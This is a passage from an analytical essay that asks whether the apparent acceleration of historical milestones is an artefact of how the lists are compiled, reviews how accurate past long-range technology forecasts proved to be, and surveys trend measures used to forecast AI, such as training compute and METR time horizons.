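Supporters of the turning-point view have begun to consider the effects of a slower pace. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* suggests that it could reduce the stress and waste caused by rapid obsolescence, short-term investment and inadequate testing. Korotayev (2024) extends his work to the early universe in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describing a separate pattern in which cosmic development slowed for several billion years after the Big Bang. This conflicts with Modis's original hypothesis that a single law has governed complexity from the beginning, since his 2002 curve accelerates from the Big Bang until about 1990.

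## Whether the pattern lies in history or in the list

Modis, Kurzweil and Korotayev disagree about where the milestone curve goes next, but all three treat the shrinking gaps between milestones as a fact about history. The main objection is that the gaps could shrink because of how people compile the lists. People know more about recent events, care more about them and divide them more finely. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, gives the example of a compiler who sums up a whole century as "the Reformation" but wants separate entries for radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet. Someone living in 1600 would probably have found as many world-changing events in the previous hundred years as a modern compiler finds in the last hundred.

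Modis raised the same doubt about his own data in his 2012 chapter, where he asked whether the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the internet was. He recalls that he kept this passage despite the editor's vehement objections.

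In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) suggested that such a bias could arise because people and societies give equal amounts of memory to intervals that keep doubling in length as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space in the history books as the period from four to eight. The few events that survive this compression would therefore be far apart in the distant past and close together near the present.

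### From even thinning to a hyperbola

Suppose that each milestone on a list is a fixed fraction r as old as the one before it. If one milestone is A years old, the next is rA years old, and the wait between them is (1 − r)A. Korotayev's rate is 1 divided by the wait, so

rate = 1/((1 − r)·A)

This is his hyperbola, C/(t* − t). The constant C is 1/(1 − r), and the singularity date t* is the date from which the compiler counts the ages, normally about when they made the list. The derivation uses nothing about evolution or technology. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* derives the same proportionality between wait and age by placing events at equal distances on a logarithmic timeline.

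Modis's 27 ages run from 10 billion years to 5 years in 26 steps, so the average ratio is

r = (5/10¹⁰)^(1/26) ≈ 0.44

This gives C ≈ 1.8, close to the 2.05 that Korotayev fitted. Panov's phases shorten by an average factor of 2.67, so r is about 0.37 and C is about 1.6, compared with a fitted value of 1.89. C depends mainly on how many milestones the compiler chose for a given span of time. The table shows what would happen if Modis had been more or less selective, assuming his list were thinned evenly.

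| Milestones from 10 billion to 5 years ago | r | C |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (every second one) | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 53 (one more in each gap) | 0.66 | 3.0 |

The constant C also depends on how the analyst dates each rate. Korotayev notes a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which C moves towards 1 if the analyst assigns each rate to the middle of the wait instead of its beginning. On an evenly thinned list with r = 0.44, this change alone lowers C from 1.8 to 1.3. We therefore can't learn much about evolution from the constant.

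Korotayev was most impressed that the exponent came out so close to 1 for both lists. But thinning a list evenly produces an exponent of exactly 1 for any value of r, so two compilers who do this will get nearly the same equation, however different their events are.

The singularity dates fit this explanation less well. Modis counted ages from 2000, so a list that thins evenly should give a singularity date of 2000, but Korotayev found 2029. Most of the difference comes from the 45-year wait between 1950 and 1995. With the exponent held at 1, the best-fitting date is about 2027 with that wait and about 2003 without it. But the date from Panov's list stays in the 2020s even without the last wait, so one unusual gap doesn't explain both results.

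### The R² of a random list

No real list is perfectly even, so we consider the opposite case, in which the dates are random. Suppose the first and last milestones are 10 billion and 5 years old, as on Modis's list, and the other 25 are scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. A milestone is then as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 100 million and 1 billion years ago. We plot the logarithm of each wait against the logarithm of the age, measured back from 2000, of the milestone that began it, and fit a straight line. Plotting rates instead of waits reverses the sign of the slope but doesn't change R².

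If A′ is the age of the next milestone, then

ln(wait) = ln A + ln(1 − A′/A)

The values of ln A are spread over a range of 21.4, and a uniform spread of that width has a variance of 21.4²/12, or about 38. The second term varies much less. There are λ = 26/21.4, or about 1.21, milestones per unit of ln A, and the variance of the second term is approximately

ψ′(1) − ψ′(1 + λ) ≈ 1.64 − 0.57 ≈ 1.08

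where ψ′ is the trigamma function, a standard function in statistics. The expected R² is therefore

R² ≈ 38/(38 + 1.08) ≈ 0.97

This calculation treats the random gaps as independent and leaves out the slight improvement in fit from fitting a line to only 26 points. Most individual lists would have an R² between about 0.95 and 0.99 and a slope within a few hundredths of 1.

The fit looks this good because age appears on both axes and covers more than nine powers of ten. Individual waits would still typically miss the line by a factor of nearly three. If we scattered the milestones just as randomly but only over the period since agriculture, R² would be about 0.85. R² also depends heavily on the choice of axes. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* reports an R² of only 0.7 for Modis's data on ordinary axes, where a few events billions of years ago determine almost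 the whole result.

In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) raises his own objection to Kurzweil's use of R² to judge how well a curve fits. He points out that a steep straight line and an almost flat one are perfectly correlated, although one would be a terrible description of the other. He prefers to judge a curve by its squared errors, measured against the uncertainty of the data.

But Modis's milestones are much more evenly spaced than chance would make them, so critics can't say that any random list would fit as well. With ages counted from 2000, his list has an R² of about 0.999, and its unexplained variance is about a twentieth of what the random list would have.

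The way compilers group events could explain this extra regularity. In a random list, some pairs of events are very close together for their age, and a compiler will usually merge such a pair into one milestone. If we divide the logarithmic scale into 27 equal stretches and put one milestone at a random point in each, the expected R² rises to about 0.996. If each milestone's date is instead the average of two random dates in its stretch, R² is about 0.999.

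Modis's procedure resembles this second case, because he clustered his entries and averaged their dates. The comparison is only approximate, since his clusters didn't have to be equally wide on a logarithmic scale, but it shows that grouping and averaging can produce a very good fit from random events. Panov divided history into phases instead, and someone who does this will also tend to avoid starting two phases close together.

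### Dates implied by single milestones

Another way to test the hyperbola is to ask what date it would have given in the past. With the constant rounded to 2, as Korotayev sometimes does, each milestone implies a singularity date of

t* = date of milestone + 2 × wait until the next milestone

The next milestone arrives when half of that time has passed. Under the rule, the singularity is therefore always as far ahead of the latest milestone as the previous milestone is behind it. The table applies the rule to Modis's dates.

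| Milestone | Date | Wait, in years | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 1,645,000 | about 1.1 million CE |
| Agriculture | 9000 BCE | 6,093 | 3186 |
| Wheel, writing | 2907 BCE | 2,470 | 2033 |
| Greek city-states, democracy | 437 BCE | 997 | 1557 |
| Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 560 | 901 | 2362 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 2089 |
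| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2025 |
| Modern physics, electricity, car | 1900 | 50 | 2000 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2040 |

A forecaster in 560, just after the Greek period gave way to the next milestone, would have predicted 1557. Nine centuries later, the next wait would have changed the forecast to 2362. The forecasts become stable only towards the end of the table, mostly because the waits get shorter. An error in a wait changes the implied date by twice as many years, so a 20 percent error moves the date by about 2,400 years for agriculture but by only 18 years for 1950. Almost any list of events from the past three centuries would give dates within several decades of the present.

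The early milestones therefore support the straight line on a log-log plot, where a 20 percent error looks equally small everywhere, but they don't help much to date the line's end.

Adding the emergence of AI in 2023, from Modis's newer list, gives an implied date of 2051. This is evidence against a fixed date of 2029, but it depends on Modis's judgement that nothing between 1995 and 2023 belonged on the list.

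These calculations make the hyperbola look better than a true hindcast would, because they all use a list compiled around 2000. A scholar in 1775 would have chosen different events. Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Western printing had appeared in about 1444, that Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540.

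Schmidhuber had found a similar pattern himself, in a list that begins with modern humans leaving Africa and has intervals that halve on the way to 2040, with most dates off by no more than about 10 percent. He told readers to be skeptical of it because he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the 2040 event. Halving each interval gives r = 0.5 and C = 2, which is close to Korotayev's constant.

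Henry Adams's 1909 calculation is a real example from another period, since one of its two end dates was only twelve years away. His method was too odd for the case to be strong evidence, but it suggests that the predicted date can shift with the date of the forecast.

### Kelly's moving singularity and Kurzweil's reply

In an essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that a chart like Kurzweil's would have shown an imminent singularity whenever somebody drew it. He also made a separate argument, that an exponential curve on ordinary axes always seems to turn vertical near its last point. The essay includes drawings by Philip Winston that extend one curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical becomes nearly flat.

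Modis makes much the same criticism of the "knee" where Kurzweil thinks exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis could move the apparent knee of one curve from time 70 to time 7 by changing the vertical scale. Modis and Kelly are right about how exponentials look, but this argument doesn't show that growth is an illusion, because a quantity with a unit, such as transistors per chip, really does double. Kelly's argument about milestone charts is more damaging because those charts don't plot an independently measured quantity.

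Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere along the curve. In his reply, he compared his "singularity" to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see. He also argued that identical doublings can have very different effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Growth from 10 million to 20 million nodes changed the world, though it looked the same on a logarithmic plot.

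He told people who extended the milestone chart that it shows only past acceleration. In his email to Washington Monthly, he pointed instead to another chart in his book, which has a linear time axis and shows how long communication technologies took to reach mass use.

Kurzweil is right that the milestone chart can't support a forecast, but his reply doesn't answer the objection about selection, which also applies to the past. The line isn't evidence that history accelerated if thinning the list evenly produces the same line either way.

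### Choosing which trend to plot

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to the choice of subject as well as the choice of dates. Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves". He argued that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was ending. Lanier didn't find this argument convincing either, but thought it was essentially the same kind of argument as Kurzweil's.

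Lanier gave another example from his childhood. The American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle and the movements of the 1960s seem to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. If anyone had plotted them, he wrote, moral progress would have appeared to reach a singularity in about 1969. Lanier thinks this progress was real, but that growth of this kind tends to be local and temporary, like the competition in body size among dinosaurs, which did not continue indefinitely.

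In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more points only makes his exponential trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really believed that some calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than the devices of 2001. He also narrowed his claim to the processing and movement of information, and argued that transport has levelled off because better communication now meets many of the needs that travel once met. Lanier had mentioned a wrong forecast in *Time* magazine, and Kurzweil answered that one failure doesn't discredit every discussion of trends.

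These are good answers for the price of computing. Anyone can add another machine to that series, and a machine that doesn't fit the curve will show up as an outlier. But adding a milestone changes the gaps around it. If a historian inserts the telegraph between the steam engine and modern physics, one long wait becomes two shorter ones, and no measurement can settle whether the telegraph belongs there. Kurzweil's restriction to information technology also leaves out agriculture, the steam engine, the car and most of biological evolution, which account for much of the length of his milestone charts.

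### Many lists and one vantage point

Kurzweil's more direct answer is that other people's lists give the same result. He supported this with a chart of fifteen lists. The points form a thick band instead of a thin line, but they have a clear overall slope.

The lists are less independent than this suggests. Modis explains that they came from his two articles, which used fourteen sets of milestones. Two of these were partly or wholly his own work, and the other twelve had strongly influenced both. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others, so it added no new information.

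Most of the remaining lists also cover only part of the period. A specialist in early humans lists many events in human evolution, while an astronomer concentrates on the early universe. Combining the lists gives extra weight to any period that several specialists happened to study. Modis thought this had made the weights uneven, and he complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the data nor estimated their uncertainty.

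Korotayev's comparison is a better test, because Panov and Modis worked separately and from different sources. Korotayev analysed the earlier Russian version of Panov's article because a later English version added four Britannica articles to its references, and Modis had also used the Britannica.

This rules out one man's taste, or a mistake in one book that both men copied, as the source of the shared equation. But Modis and Panov both worked around 2000, both wanted to connect the origin of life with current events, and both chose between 20 and 30 entries. That is enough for the thinning formula to give two similar hyperbolas. Comparing lists drawn from different sources can reveal errors in those sources, but detecting a bias that comes from living at a particular time requires compilers from different times. Kurzweil's historians can't reveal such a bias because, as Schmidhuber observed,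 they are all contemporaries.

Modis argues that restricting a list to the most important events solves much of the problem, because a handful of such events, chosen from 700,000 years, should still be known today. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten any comparable event in so short a period.

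He is probably right that nobody has forgotten a second industrial revolution, but the bias can also arise when a compiler combines old events and separates recent ones. One of Modis's entries joins the fall of Rome, the Muslim conquests and the invention of zero, which together span several centuries. The twentieth century has separate entries for 1900, 1950 and 1995. A historian in the year 3000 might well combine those three into an "electronic revolution", which would remove the shortest waits from the list.

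### Population growth as a rival explanation

The acceleration could also be real but have a simpler cause than evolution building on its own results. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), a post on the blog that later described the "special present" fallacy, compares the rate of Modis's milestones with world population over the last two thousand years. The two lines have about the same slope on a log-log plot. The post concludes that more people make more breakthroughs, at a steady two or so per century for every billion people.

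A rough check gives a lower figure, nearer one milestone per century per billion people than two. The wait after 1900 was 50 years, a rate of two milestones per century, when there were about 1.6 billion people, so the ratio was about 1.2. The same calculation gives roughly 0.6 for the wait that began in 560, 0.8 for 1461, 1.0 for 1775 and 0.9 for 1950. The ratio therefore stayed within a factor of about two while the population grew more than tenfold. If AI in 2023 is the next milestone after the internet, the ratio after 1995 was about 0.6.

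Unlike Kurzweil's theory, this explanation predicts that milestones will stop speeding up when the population stops growing. It uses the same mechanism as Kremer's growth model. But it rests on only a few waits between milestones and can't apply to the billions of years before there were people. The blogger suspected selection was responsible for the pattern in that period, but guessed that population was the main influence in recent history. Selection and population growth are hard to tell apart on the existing lists, because population and evenly thinned milestones both follow a hyperbola.

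### Evidence that could separate acceleration from selection

Lists written long ago would provide the most direct test. One could collect general histories from around 1700, 1800 and 1900, extract their turning points by a fixed rule, and fit a hyperbola to each list. If history was heading towards a singularity in the 2020s, the older lists should point to roughly the same date, though with larger errors the further away it was. If selection creates the pattern, each fitted date should instead fall close to when the list was written. These predictions differ by centuries, so even rough dates might be enough to distinguish them.

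A researcher could also fix the criterion before looking at the dates, for instance by defining a major technology as one that reached a quarter of households, and then record how many years each took to do so. Kurzweil's chart of adoption times is a step in this direction because it measures adoption in years, which other people can check. But it covers a few communication technologies that he chose. A fair sample would also need slow or incomplete adoptions, including kitchen appliances, vehicles and products that never reached a quarter of households.

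Evidence from outside the lists shows that selection doesn't fully explain the pattern. World output and population clearly grew faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it, and the cost of computing fell far faster after 1945. Those findings don't depend on which events someone considers important. They support the view that change has sped up over the last few centuries, with interruptions and slowdowns, but not that it follows one smooth curve going back to the origin of life.

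For the earlier period, Korotayev cites his research with Alexander Markov, which found that the diversity of marine life has followed a hyperbola since animals became common. Counts of fossil groups are better evidence than a list of evolutionary revolutions because they have a unit. But the counts are also subject to selection, because younger rocks are more plentiful and their fossils are often better preserved. The number of known groups can therefore rise towards the present even if the number of groups alive at the time didn't.

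## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

People have published technology forecasts that gave dates for decades, and a few researchers have scored them. These studies test what forecasters said at the time, which hindcasts do not. The success rates range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn was an American nuclear strategist who turned to forecasting in the 1960s. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each item from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, while a 3 meant that the innovation hadn't happened yet. An item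 counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The rule was fairly strict, since a forecast would fail with an average of 2.125, which is what it would get if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes the difference to computers and communication equipment already getting better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

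This is plausible, but some visible trends did not last. By 1967, aircraft speed records had also been rising for sixty years, and they stopped rising within a decade. Looking back at the same period in *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) concluded that someone who extrapolated the 1966 pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where that person would have expected too little.

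Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser found a second list in the book that makes a looser reading of this claim unlikely. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. The innovations on the main list should therefore each have had a probability above about 83 percent.

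### Success rates by method and horizon

A larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of about 300 forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

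Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38 to 39 percent for horizons of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about dates. Experts' forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Events happened earlier than forecast about as often as they happened later.

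Mullins (2018), one of the researchers, then repeated the exercise in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* with longer horizons and more subjects, including population and the economy. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could establish the outcome of 435. This time the success rate barely varied with the horizon. It was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that.

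The permitted error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out. A constant success rate therefore suggests that forecast dates become less accurate at longer horizons, with errors growing roughly in proportion to the horizon.

Quantitative trend analysis again did well, with 48 percent of its forecasts right, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. But half of the correct trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. Without that report, the rate falls to 37 percent, about the same as for computer models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the comparison may reflect a few documents as much as the methods.

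The scoring rule can also give odd results. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from the Mullins study, which he had commissioned, partly because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. One forecast in the study, from 1972, was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast missed, but it would count as a success under a 30 percent window, which runs from about 1992 to 2008.

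### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti's own study has the most favourable result. They collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, a magazine article and a think-tank report. Ten senior US Army scientists then graded the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that were partly right. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had fully tested it, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally.

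The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it resembles Albright's result for civilian technology.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average grade of 2 or lower from eight judges | about 45% |
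| Fye and colleagues, long-term forecasts only | part of about 300 | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Usually the same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Differences in the scoring rules explain part of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain kind of drone by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the drone was available by 2020. Under the 30 percent rule it would be a failure, because the drone arrived 15 years early and the rule allows an error of only about seven years.

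They had also left out statements that were too vague to grade. The remaining forecasts include some near-opposites. One forecaster predicted no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft. There is a similar pair on electromagnetic guns. In each pair, one forecast was likely to be right whatever happened.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation: they didn't count important technologies that nobody had forecast. A forecaster who names ten devices that later exist but misses the one that decides a war would get a perfect score. They also published their scores two years before the target date. Kott and Perconti (2025) still put the accuracy at "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College. Both were senior officials at the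 Army's research laboratory when they did the original study, and such laboratories use long-range forecasts to plan their research. The study is good evidence that informed people can name many of the technologies that will exist in twenty years, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can predict when those technologies will appear.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil made unusually many predictions for specific dates in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he has graded many of them himself. He counted 102 of 108 as right in an early tally, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* examines. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded a longer list and counted 127 of 147 as right, or 86 percent.

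Other people have given Kurzweil much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the grades that nine volunteers gave to 172 statements about 2009. Another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 in the same way. The table shows the percentage of assessments in each category.

| Target year | True | Weakly true | Undecided | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
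| 2009 | 27 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 32 |
| 2019 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 50 |

The share of predictions that were at least weakly true fell from 42 percent after ten years to 24 percent after twenty. A separate, less carefully organised group put the share for the 2009 predictions at 30 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Someone who treats the sentence as a single prediction could call it wrong, or mostly right. This choice can change the measured accuracy a lot. If predictions have three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, only 34 percent of the predictions will be right in full.

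Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested other reasons. Kurzweil seems to call a product common once people can buy it, while most readers would take "common" to mean that they see it often. He may think some technologies are more advanced than they are, and the volunteers may not know about the latest ones. Some predictions also overlap. A forecaster can count the continuation of Moore's law as one prediction or as separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and several kinds of software, which will mostly succeed or fail together.

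Even an agreed percentage wouldn't show how skilled Kurzweil was at forecasting, because some predictions are much easier than others. Dan Luu, who disputes Kurzweil's 86 percent, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, which Caplan achieved largely by making very cautious predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones.

### Computing per dollar and what people did with it

Some of Kurzweil's predictions extended a measured series, so we can calculate their error. He predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20,000 trillion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an expensive Apple desktop that managed about 11 trillion and concludes that he was off by a factor of about 1,000, though its own figures give a factor closer to 1,800.

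An all-in-one desktop isn't the cheapest way to buy computing, though. Spending the whole $6,000 on gaming graphics cards in 2019 would have bought roughly 70 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, about 300 times too few. With the less precise arithmetic used for neural networks, it would have been about 40 times too few.

The error came from the growth rate he assumed. For 2009 he had predicted a trillion calculations per second for $1,000, which a PC could reach with its graphics card included. Getting from there to his 2019 figure required computing per dollar to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months. The performance per dollar of graphics processors actually doubled about every two and a half years, a 16-fold improvement over the decade. Moravec's more cautious forecast for 2015 came much closer. A forecaster with a measured series can therefore still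 go wrong by assuming that growth will speed up, but others can use the series to find and correct the error.

The volunteers unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, all about virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and simulated touch to be so convincing that many people would prefer it for sex even when their partner was nearby. Cheaper computing helped make virtual reality headsets possible, but a price curve couldn't show whether people would want to use them in these ways. Kay gives the older example of the automated department store, which was technically feasible by 1998 but which shoppers didn't want.

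Some social predictions did come true. The two that the volunteers rated highest were that a human underclass would still exist, and that people would protect their privacy with very strong encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. The prediction about privacy was far from obvious in 1999. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software much better. Speech recognition and automatic translation had become good enough for everyday use, though only in the previous few years.

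### Why old forecasts teach so little

In Open Philanthropy's review, Muehlhauser tried to learn from past forecasts how much a grant-maker should trust new ones. He reports finding few large studies, all of which had serious problems.

Vague wording is the most obvious difficulty in judging old forecasts. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was about 3 percent too high. It is harder to judge a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early computer networks of the 1970s might qualify if wide access means thousands of people, but if it means a billion, the forecast was more than a decade too early.

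Even a clearly worded forecast can become hard to check. Mullins had to deal with forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and about gross national product, which governments had largely stopped using as their main measure of output.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so we can't compare their accuracy with their confidence. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure, but not for someone who claimed 90 percent. Without a benchmark, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend, it is also hard to tell whether the forecasts were difficult. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, because nobody had arranged to check their answers.

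The forecasts people remember may not be representative. Open Philanthropy's review says that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few famous successes, while sceptics list a few famous failures. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. If only that person's answers are still in print thirty years later, the person will seem to have been highly skilled at forecasting.

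The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in his long-running study of political experts. He asked questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. Accuracy declined towards chance at horizons of about five years, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed from popular accounts. The published results he used mostly covered forecasts three to five years ahead, about elections, economies and borders rather than inventions.

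### Forecasts of trends and forecasts of revolutions

Readers can score a forecast of a measured quantity every year. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast, for example, gives a median price and a range for each year up to 2030, so readers can see long before then if it is going wrong, although the yearly scores aren't independent.

A forecast that another revolution is due by some date gives no such warning. Even after the date has passed, people may disagree about whether the revolution happened. For example, the accuracy of Modis's logistic forecast depends on which year one picks for the emergence of AI. If the forecaster doesn't set a date, the forecast can come true but can never fail.

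Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode would be easy to confirm, because everyone would notice if the world economy started to double every few weeks. But he expected the change within about a century, so decades of ordinary growth wouldn't prove him wrong.

One remedy is to name the judges in advance. Open Philanthropy's review describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether two companies would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices worked. Because people could disagree about what is convincing, the question named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Someone who expects a new technological revolution by 2050 could do the same with a panel of historians. The forecast could then be judged wrong, although it would be partly about the historians' opinions, and some of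 them might die before the vote.

There is very little evidence on how forecasts more than thirty years ahead have turned out. In 2018, Kott and Perconti found only two earlier studies with data on technology forecasts more than 25 years ahead. One was Albright's, and the other covered 18 statements about mental health care that experts had made in 1981. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 were right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time. In 2014, newspapers praised the predictions that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic score for them.

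Economists have tested statistical forecasts up to fifty years ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* finds that forecast ranges for output growth, inflation and productivity growth that were meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time did so in the typical country, but results varied widely between countries. These tests rely on long yearly records from many countries, and no such records exist for a technology that hasn't been invented yet.

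## Trend lines used to forecast AI

Most current AI forecasts start from a measured series, mainly the computing power used to train a model, the length of the tasks models can complete, or an index that combines many tests into one score. All three are more like a transistor count than a list of milestones, but none directly measures whether AI could replace a researcher or transform an economy.

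### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every five or six months. It grew much faster than chips improved because developers also bought far more chips.

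Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute. Forecasters multiply training compute by these algorithmic gains to get "effective compute". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would double about every four and a half months even if training compute stayed the same.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵. Three more years of growth at the old rate would give between 1 × 10²⁷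 and 3 × 10²⁷, over ten times what most of those Claude models used. The trend in the largest models may still have held, since other companies may have trained larger ones, but training compute alone is a poor guide to capabilities. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The time horizon isn't how long a model can work unaided, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

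METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent but only a little over one hour at 80 percent.

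Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for recent models. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, so a 12-hour horizon ten months later also implies a doubling roughly every four months.

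The estimates for individual models are much less certain. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed successfully on just five of them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of analysis.

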